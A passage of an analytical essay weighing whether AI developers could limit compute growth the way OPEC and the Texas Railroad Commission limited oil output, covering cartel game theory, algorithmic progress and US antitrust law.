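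Suppose the leaders are six months ahead, and half of the followers' progress comes from their own work while the other half is proportional to the leaders' pace. If the leaders halve their pace, the followers slow to 75% of their previous pace. They then need 24 months to catch up, compared with 12 if they were fully independent.

The year is a judgment, not a measurement, by a group that wants AI development to slow down, and it applies to a halt by every American developer. A consortium of five would leave out Amazon and smaller American companies, which could keep discovering methods that others could copy. Followers can also keep distilling the leaders' existing models for a while, but as they get closer to the frontier, they have less left to copy and must do more of the research themselves.

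Slower progress could help the leaders protect their lead. The AI Futures Project says American companies' security is far from good enough to stop a determined government from stealing their models, so if the companies race ahead, China could steal the results almost at once. If they used the extra time to improve security, they might have a larger lead by the time the models became most dangerous, but a compute allowance doesn't control how they use that time.

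Oil has no close parallel to outside developers' reliance on members' research. Shale drillers can improve their wells whether or not Saudi Arabia keeps pumping, and they get a better price when it pumps less. Developers outside a compute agreement could therefore add enough chips to offset much of the members' restraint and still have their models delayed, as long as they depended on the members' research.

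### Limiting chips at the source

An agreement could limit how many chips manufacturers produce, which would require far fewer companies to take part than recruiting every developer that could buy chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

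Barnett, who studies how governments could restrain AI, concludes that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Chips in use are still fairly concentrated in large data centers, but owners can move them, and smugglers leave no formal records. Old chips would also matter less each year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so makers sold about two-thirds of it that year.

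A production limit prevents leakage because nobody makes the extra chips, but it doesn't determine who gets the chips that are made. Suppose the five developers together plan to add 600 units, outsiders plan to add another 600, and chipmakers agree to produce only 900. The five are the richest buyers, so they might outbid everyone else and still add their 600, leaving 300 for the outsiders. World compute would grow by 300 less than planned, but frontier developers would grow as fast as before. To slow them too, the agreement would need a production limit of 900 and an allowance that let members add only 300. Outsiders could then add the 600 they had planned, but no more.

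Chip makers would also be more like OPEC than the developers are, because they sell the product they would be limiting. Scarcity would raise the price of each chip they still sold, which could make them more willing to cooperate. But higher prices would also reward new competitors, just as high oil prices paid for oil development in the North Sea. Chinese companies already design and manufacture AI chips, although they lack the most advanced equipment, and a shortage of foreign chips would give them more customers.

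Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so new chip makers would probably take much longer to arrive than shale drillers did. Better algorithms may be the more immediate problem. By various estimates, they cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, an outsider could match the leaders' models of two years ago with a ninth of the compute, and a limit on new chips would not affect the chips the outsider already owned.

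## Is the temptation to break ranks stronger in AI than in oil?

If outsiders expanded, a member of a compute consortium would know it could do the same. OPEC's members have faced that temptation for decades, and most have given in to some extent. AI developers would probably feel it more strongly, because restraint would do less for their income than it does for an oil producer's, and a developer that cheated might keep its advantage after the others found out. Fear of where a race might lead could still hold them back.

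### What a member gets for holding back

| | Oil | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for restraint | A higher price for every barrel sold | Lower risk, and perhaps lower spending and higher AI prices |
| Others who benefit | Outside producers | Everyone, including cheats |
| Cost of restraint | Sales now, though the oil stays in the ground | Sales now, and slower research |
| A cheat's gain | Income from extra barrels | Income from extra compute, and a possible lead |
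| Damage from cheating | A lower price | More risk, which the cheat also bears |

A compute allowance could save its members a lot of money, mainly what they spend just to keep up with rivals. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Another year of that growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to $160 billion. If it only doubled, it would reach $80 billion. Anthropic could spend less without an agreement, but it keeps buying because it expects the compute to be worth more than it costs.

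Lower risk is the stated purpose of a compute limit, and no developer can charge for it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how this weakens restraint. Three companies each decide what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, while finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company acting alone accepts another month of delay only if:

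risk avoided ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Gan assumes that there are 3 companies (N) and that the monthly discount rate (r) is 0.25%. He sets κ, which measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, at 7.5%, and π, the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, at one half. With these values, a month of delay has to avoid about 8.3% of risk, measured as cumulative hazard, to be worthwhile. If one rule bound all three companies, none would lose ground by waiting, and avoiding 0.25% would be enough.

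In Gan's analysis, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under the common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, and the industry gets just 27% of the risk reduction from the common rule.

Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set κ so that the racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore illustrates the incentive but does not measure it. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, a racing company still demands 6.9 times as much risk reduction per month as the common rule requires.

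In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

### Does slowing AI keep its price up?

Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* (2026), an essay from a newsletter on AI economics, argues that the US government already restricts AI supply much as OPEC restricts oil supply. In June 2026 an executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models, which it began to restore on 1 July. OpenAI agreed to offer its newest model to government-approved customers first.

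The essay accepts that the security concerns are genuine but argues that delaying better and cheaper models supports the price of existing ones, whatever the motive. It reports that the price of a given level of AI capability had been falling about 50-fold a year, but fell only about 6% in the first part of 2026.

The economic logic is sound, since buyers pay more when supply is short, even if sellers limited it for safety. But a 30-day review is a weak restriction. It delays each release by a month, after which models arrive as often as before, whereas a quota keeps oil off the market for as long as it lasts. The timing is also a problem, because the essay appeared in July and most of the months behind its 6% figure came before the review existed.

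Divergent Compute acknowledges other possible causes, such as hardware costs, and says it will drop the theory if prices start falling fast again despite the review. It thinks H100s are in growing oversupply, so it also takes their rising rental price as a sign of managed supply. Epoch AI attributes the rise to OpenAI and Anthropic buying so much compute, which seems more plausible.

A compute allowance would restrict supply more directly than a release review. If it left members with less compute to serve customers, they could charge more, at least until customers moved to outsiders. The higher prices would make the agreement more valuable to members, somewhat as they do in OPEC, but would also make each chip above the allowance more profitable.

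### The barrel is gone but the lead remains

Unlike oil output, which is a flow, compute is a stock that developers build up over time. A country that exceeds its quota sells each extra barrel only once, but a developer that exceeds its limit keeps what it learned from the extra chips even after switching them off. If developers can use AI models to help build the next ones, a developer with a better model can also do its next round of research faster.

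A rough calculation of such a lead assumes, as Gan does, that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Developer B would then do research about 22% faster with the 240 units it built than with the 160 it was allowed, which would put it about 2.7 months further ahead after a year. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so that could change who is ahead.

In the five-producer market, a cheat earned 900 once and then 278 in every period after the agreement collapsed. Suppose it also keeps a lasting gain of g per period. Cheating is then worth:

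900 + (278 + g)δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping to the quota, which pays 500 every period, is at least as good when:

δ ≥ 400 / (622 − g)

| Cheat's lasting gain per period | Weight it must put on next period | Highest yearly interest rate at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 222 or more | Impossible | None |
| 200 at first, halving every period | 0.74 | 35% |

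With a lasting gain of 222, the cheat earns as much after the collapse as it did under the agreement, so the threat of collapse can't deter it, no matter how patient it is. A lead that fades weakens the deterrent much less. Competitors have so far tended to catch up within months, which puts AI closer to the bottom of the table. If AI automates more of its own development, leads could last longer or even grow.

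### Gan's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months, continue their safety research and monitor each other. But they keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months. Two years in, the follower has 16 times as much compute and can close the same gap in 5.7 months. The leader then has less than half as much time to respond, even though its lead looks unchanged.

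Each country receives 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. When a country detects a secret advance in time, it restarts and both end up racing. If p is the chance of timely detection, complying is at least as good as cheating when:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

The countries therefore need at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. As the time to respond shrinks, they must monitor more intensively to keep that chance, but neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's baseline cost, they need at least 6.89 months to respond, and they have less than that after month 18.9.

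| Change from the baseline | Response time needed, in months | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

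Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so worth more to both sides. The model no longer applies after month 31.8, because the pause would end on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact months. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimate that a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

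Companies under a growth limit would go on improving their models, so a cheat would gain less ground than it would against a rival that had stopped. The limit would also slow the growth in compute, which determines how long cooperation lasts in Gan's model. For two equal countries, where a cheat needs 12 months at the outset to gain a decisive lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 under Gan's formula. If compute doubled only once a year, as in the invented consortium, and the cheat still needed 12 months at the outset, cooperation would last until about month 22.

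On the other hand, the leading companies are closer together than Gan's leader and follower, which leaves less time to respond. Cheating on a growth limit would also be harder to recognize than cheating on a pause, when any large training run aimed at a more capable model is a breach. Under a growth limit, inspectors would have to establish how many chips the run used.

### Rivalry moves to research and algorithms

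A developer could speed up its research without exceeding its allowance by taking compute away from its customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so in principle it could have doubled its research compute without adding chips. Dean and Larsen would limit research compute directly. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and gives most of the freed compute to customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

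Developers would also compete on algorithms, which let them get more from the same chips. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about threefold a year from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
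- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. It counts better training data as well as better algorithms.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from an AI safety research institute, measures how quickly developers can reproduce a level of capability that somebody has already reached.

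Researchers multiply growth in computing power by algorithmic progress to get growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly increases of 1.5-fold in hardware performance, 2.5-fold in spending and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the result down to tenfold a year.

The next table shows how much a consortium could slow the growth of effective compute by limiting its members to doubling their compute each year instead of tripling it. This assumes the limit has no effect on algorithms.

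| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute grows without the limit | With the limit | Delay in reaching a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 2-fold | 44 months |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 6-fold | 8.5 months |
| 10-fold | 30-fold | 20-fold | 3.3 months |

That assumption probably underestimates how much the limit would slow progress. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of what looks like steady invention may come from using a few ideas at larger and larger scale, and a compute limit would slow that too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so capabilities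 stop improving if compute stops growing.

But Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, perhaps because of better data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI can do all AI research, progress could plausibly accelerate even on a fixed number of chips. Experiments would still need compute, and training each new model could take months, but more efficient algorithms would speed up both experiments and training.

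It is also unclear how much extra effort developers would put into algorithms. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from a group that studies the future of AI, doubts that people who scale up training could easily switch to inventing algorithms, or that a company would have neglected useful algorithms before the limit. But a developer that saved tens of billions of dollars on chips could at least spend more on data and researchers. An oil producer under a quota can reduce its costs, but it can't make 100 barrels as useful as 300.

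### Would developers catch up when the limit ended?

Critics of compute limits fear a sudden jump in capability when a limit ends. AI Impacts compares two simple models of what would happen. In the first, developers quickly return to where they would have been without the limit. In the second, they resume their old rate of progress but never catch up. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

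Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each training run. A run with 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had completed one with 10^27 a year earlier. AI products also fund further research and help with it, and a limit would hold back both the funding and the help. In Gan's model of competing companies, catch-up is partial. A company that halves the share of its compute going to research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is no longer than that because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

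The temptation to cheat also depends on how quickly developers could catch up once the limit ended. If they could catch up quickly, a company would lose little of its lead by waiting, but the sudden jump when the limit ended would be dangerous. If they couldn't, a company would lose ground by waiting, but there would be no sudden jump. Opponents who say that a limit would both ruin the leaders and cause an explosion later are therefore relying on conflicting assumptions.

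The kind of limit matters too. A limit on total compute would leave members without spare chips of their own. If they instead moved chips from research to customers, as Dean and Larsen propose, they could move them back very quickly. If new algorithms work best at large scale, developers might also have several years of untested ideas ready for the first large run.

In either case, a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or a developer evades it, so a consortium could reduce the danger by raising the limit gradually. That takes time, and Lifland thinks making the risks very small requires many years of slower development. Dean and Larsen say their own cap might gain a year, which they see as time to set up something more durable.

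### Does a shared fear make restraint easier?

AI developers have some advantages over oil producers in holding to a limit. OPEC+ had to set baselines for twenty countries in 2022, while five companies lead in AI. Oil ministers don't expect overproduction to destroy their countries, but the heads of AI companies publicly discuss catastrophe, and several have asked for coordination. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026.

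Five companies may still be too many. In the main version of Gan's model, two companies spend 11% of their compute on capabilities research, three spend 50%, and four or five spend 95%, the most the model allows. With more companies, each has more rivals to beat and takes account of a smaller part of the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh ask how much fear two profit-seeking firms need before they restrain themselves. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster can strike only when the better model is ahead of it. If the yearly risk in that situation is constant, the firms can't sustain a safe pace unless:

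risk ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress relative to full-speed development, α is the rate at which a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit, and β is the rate at which a rival's year of development lowers it. Suppose g is one half, α is 20% and β is 10%. The firms always race if the yearly risk is below 5%. Between 5% and 10%, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable.

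The thresholds rise with profits. If development raised and lowered profits ten times as fast, the firms would need to believe the yearly risk was at least 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10% for the total risk of catastrophe, not the yearly risk. Some company leaders may be more worried, but they also answer to investors. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

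Secrecy weakens restraint further in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build a lead before its rival sees the new AI system, and that lead keeps raising its profits afterward. Firms can keep to a safe pace despite longer delays in detection if they think AI is more dangerous. With the same figures and a discount rate of 15%, the delay can be about two years if the yearly risk is 6%, and about eight years if it is 8%.

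Developers also have to believe that their rivals are afraid. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that suspect a rival would race on under any circumstances. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is middling, they may stop at once or never, and faster detection can at first make matters worse because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

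At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

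## Would the law allow it, and what changes when a government enforces the quotas?

An enforceable agreement between AI companies would be hard to design, and in the United States it might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. OPEC's members have done this openly since 1982, and they avoid liability because they are governments.

### Why American courts leave OPEC alone

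In 1978 the International Association of Machinists, a labor union whose members were paying more for gasoline, sued OPEC and its member countries for fixing prices. The defendants won even though they never appeared in court. Foreign governments are immune from lawsuits in the United States unless the case concerns their commercial activities, and in 1979 a federal judge ruled that a country's decisions about how to extract its own oil are governmental rather than commercial.

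An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1981 for a different reason. Under the act of state doctrine, American courts avoid judging what foreign governments do officially in their own territory, and the court thought a ruling on OPEC could interfere with US diplomacy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Since 2000, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act (NOPEC), which would remove both defenses and let the Justice Department sue OPEC's members. The House passed versions in 2007 and 2008, and a Senate committee approved one in 2022, but none has become law. Opponents, including the American oil industry's main trade association, fear that other countries would retaliate.

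Companies can sometimes share this protection if a foreign government orders them to coordinate. The Swiss company Roche had no such order, and in 1999 it paid a $500 million criminal fine for its part in the vitamin cartels. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices. The companies lost before a jury but won on appeal in 2021, because Chinese law had required them to coordinate. American AI developers that set up their own consortium would be in Roche's position. Chinese developers that limited their compute on their government's orders might have the same defense as the vitamin C makers.

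### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover a great many ordinary contracts, so courts usually apply one of two tests, which the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification for them.

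The Supreme Court considered an output quota in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games each university could show on television. The Court said such limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams must agree on some rules to play each other. The NCAA still lost because its quota reduced the number of televised games and raised their price.

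Courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. AI developers could argue that no court has assessed a compute allowance. They could hardly use the NCAA's argument, because each already sells AI without the others' cooperation.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful. A compute consortium would have to make a very similar argument, that competing at full speed is too dangerous.

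Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the risks differ mainly in scale.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

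Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. The table's third column, which applies the versions to compute, is inferred.

| Version | How developers would pause | Counterpart for compute | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Each announces its own limit | Low, because there is no agreement |
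| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with each other | A consortium sets a total and divides it | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells the others to pause when one developer's model fails | An auditor assigns each developer its allowance | Lower, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | A law makes them pause | A law sets the allowances | None |

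A compute allowance would probably be harder to defend than a pause. A pause starts when a model fails a test and ends when the developers have dealt with the problem, while an allowance would apply whether or not anyone had found a dangerous model. Giving each member a fixed share would also look a lot like dividing up a market. Because developers use compute to serve customers, the limit could reduce what they sell today as well as what they invent.

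The consortium's lawyers could reply that compute is an input and that members could still sell more by using their chips better. This argument might not help much, because competitors can also break the law by colluding as buyers. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay farmers for beets. Chip makers and cloud companies, as well as the consortium's customers, might therefore sue it.

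Hiring a mutual auditor wouldn't solve the problem either. An auditor could safely check a limit that each developer chose for itself. But when developers divide a fixed total, a larger allowance for one means smaller allowances for the others. Felstead worries about this kind of link, in which one company's result restricts another's output.

### The evidence that a good agreement leaves behind

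Developers could make their agreement less formal, but that would weaken it. Felstead points out that a pause works better if members make firm commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and face consequences for cheating. Those features also prove in court that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Cartels with compensation schemes had a much lower risk of breaking down in Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 81 cartels, but researchers know about these schemes because the authorities convicted the cartels. If a compute consortium recorded each member's allowance, its excess and the cuts it owed, plaintiffs could use those records to prove much of their case.

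Losing such a case could be very expensive, because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that slower progress had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. The damages would be $1.2 billion, tripled to $3.6 billion, and each defendant could be liable for the full amount. A friendly federal government couldn't prevent such lawsuits. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and customers can file class actions.

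### The first lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September 2026, accusing them of agreeing to slow down AI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on executives' public statements and on press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

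The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that some conversations between the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs even cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating.

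Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own. They say such an agreement makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable. In Alaga and Schuett's terms, the plaintiffs would say the companies have a pausing agreement, and the companies would say they are pausing voluntarily.

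The public evidence of a deal looks weak. The executives endorsed slower progress without naming a rate, and competitors can lawfully make similar decisions as long as they haven't agreed to. The weeks of joint work help the plaintiffs most, although the companies may have spent that time on safety tests. Members of a compute consortium couldn't argue that they had no agreement, because they would have agreed on a quota for each company.

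### Do developers need an exemption?

Some lawyers think the companies exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November debate, asked contributors whether antitrust law can already accommodate safety cooperation or companies need clearer guidance.

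Felstead partly agrees with Miller. He expects courts would probably allow most safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing accident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But courts could allow all of this and still forbid competitors to divide up compute.

Congress could change that. A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages. It doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members sell or divide a market between them. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending it to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce risk, as long as the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. An allowance that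 expired every year would meet the time-limit condition. But Felstead has in mind limits triggered by specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, and a standing limit on compute would apply without one.

He also discusses a narrower exemption for sharing information, modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. Such an exemption might let developers exchange warnings about dangerous models, but it would not let them set quotas.

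Federal agencies could act faster than Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither new guidelines nor a review would stop private plaintiffs from suing.

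The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets companies make voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises for national defense, and companies can cite that approval as a defense in antitrust cases. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Developers would need an administration that considered slower AI development a matter of national defense.

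### Is safety a pretext?

The Trump administration has shown no such enthusiasm. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", which implies that the companies want to protect their businesses from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

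Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more moderate criticism. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and thinks an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he doesn't want the AI industry to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

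Critics can reasonably suspect a consortium of shutting out competitors, because dividing its total in proportion to current compute would keep the leaders in the lead. But a private consortium would be bad at shutting out competitors, because it couldn't restrain outsiders, who would find more chips for sale and customers that the members could no longer serve. The charge is more serious for quotas that a government enforces, since a government could restrain outsiders too and might then prevent any newcomer from catching up.

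A court wouldn't have to decide whether the developers were sincere. Stan notes that the California complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The engineers lost in 1978 even though they, too, may have believed their argument.

### The glut in East Texas

Private oil companies in Texas operated under quotas for decades without breaking antitrust law, because a state agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, set the quotas. OPEC's founders used the commission as a model. Venezuela's oil minister, Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, had studied its methods, and his Saudi counterpart, Abdullah Tariki, had studied petroleum geology in Texas.

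American law gave oil to whoever brought it to the surface. When several people owned land above the same reservoir, each had to pump quickly or lose oil to the neighbors. In October 1930 drillers discovered a huge field in East Texas, under land held by hundreds of small owners. By the summer of 1931 it was producing close to a million barrels a day, and the price of its oil had dropped from about a dollar a barrel to around ten cents. The rush also wasted oil, because pumping too fast lowers the pressure that pushes oil out of the reservoir.

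The commission ordered East Texas producers to cut production in the spring of 1931. Many ignored the order, and in July a federal court struck it down because Texas law let the commission prevent physical waste but not match production to demand. In August the governor declared martial law and sent the National Guard to shut the field. Courts later ruled this illegal too. The Texas legislature did not let the commission take demand into account until November 1932.

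Producers continued to sell "hot oil" pumped above their legal limit. They laid secret pipelines, forged paperwork and moved oil by truck at night. Small refineries turned it into gasoline and sold much of it in other states, where Texas officials had no power. Congress first tried to stop this trade in 1933, but in January 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that the law had given the president too much discretion. In February, nearly four years after the first order, Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act, which made it a federal crime to ship illegal oil across state lines and let the government seize it. The quotas held much better after that.

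Many small producers thought the quotas were a plot by the big oil companies, and they had some reason to. Ross Sterling, the governor who shut the field, had co-founded Humble Oil, and the general commanding his troops was a lawyer for the company that became Texaco.

### The same restraint, legal and illegal

Major oil companies also tried to deal with the glut privately, and in 1935 and 1936 they organized a program to buy surplus gasoline from small refineries so that it wouldn't push prices down. The Justice Department prosecuted them, and in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) the Supreme Court ruled that the program was price fixing and illegal per se. The companies argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved of it, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

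Three years later, in *Parker v. Brown*, the same Court upheld a California program that restricted how many raisins growers could sell. The program didn't violate antitrust law because the state had ordered the restriction. Later cases established that a state must clearly adopt such a policy and actively supervise it, so it can't simply give competitors permission to collude.

In September 2026, state lawmakers sent frontier laboratories a letter asking them to agree on their own pacing framework. Under these rulings, that letter could not protect the laboratories from antitrust law. If those states passed a law that set compute limits and supervised them, a developer could follow it with much less antitrust risk.

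### How Texas set its quotas

Each month, the commission held a hearing where oil buyers said how much they wanted to buy. It compared these figures with a federal forecast of demand and set a production total for the state. It then divided the total among fields and wells, giving each well an "allowable", the most it could produce that month. The commission didn't need the producers' consent, whereas OPEC needs every member's.

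The limits could be very strict. In 1962 Texas held most of its large wells to about 27% of their official rate, the equivalent of eight days of production a month. The limits left the state with spare capacity, which it used to help replace lost Middle Eastern oil during the crises of 1956 and 1967. But American production peaked in 1970 while demand kept growing. For April 1972 the commission allowed wells to produce at 100%, which ended effective rationing, and OPEC soon took control of the market.

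### What enforcement added

In the market with five equal producers, a producer that cheats gains 400 in the first period, and members keep to their quotas only because they fear the agreement will collapse. A government can instead fine the cheat and keep the quotas in place. If it catches half of all cheats, a fine of 800 cancels the expected gain, even for a producer that doesn't care about the future.

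A lasting lead makes the necessary fine much larger. Suppose the cheat also gains 222 in every later period, the level at which the threat of collapse stopped working altogether. For a producer that weights each period at 0.9 of the one before:

expected gain = 400 + 222 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 2,400

With a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about 4,800, almost ten periods of profit. Few companies could pay that. Confiscation, which the Connally Act allowed for illegal oil, might work better. The closest equivalent in AI would be to make a developer delete any model it had trained with too much compute. In 2021, the FTC made a photo company delete its face recognition algorithms because the company had misused customers' photos. Even after a deletion, the developer's researchers would keep whatever they had learned.

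The federal government also protected the Texas quotas from outside supply by restricting oil imports from 1959 to 1973, after cheap foreign oil began to undermine them. A private consortium couldn't do anything like this to its outside competitors.

### Waste, favoritism and higher prices

The Texas system was expensive. The commission exempted many wells that produced very little, so cheap, productive wells had to make most of the cuts while expensive ones kept pumping. Because each well had its own quota, owners drilled far more wells than they needed to drain the oil. East Texas alone had roughly 25,000 wells by the end of the 1930s.

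Texans elected the commissioners, and small producers had a lot of votes. One large company complained that the rules let its rich wells produce little more than its neighbors' poor ones, but in 1940 the Supreme Court refused to second-guess the commission. A presidential task force estimated that the import limits cost consumers about $5 billion in 1969 alone.

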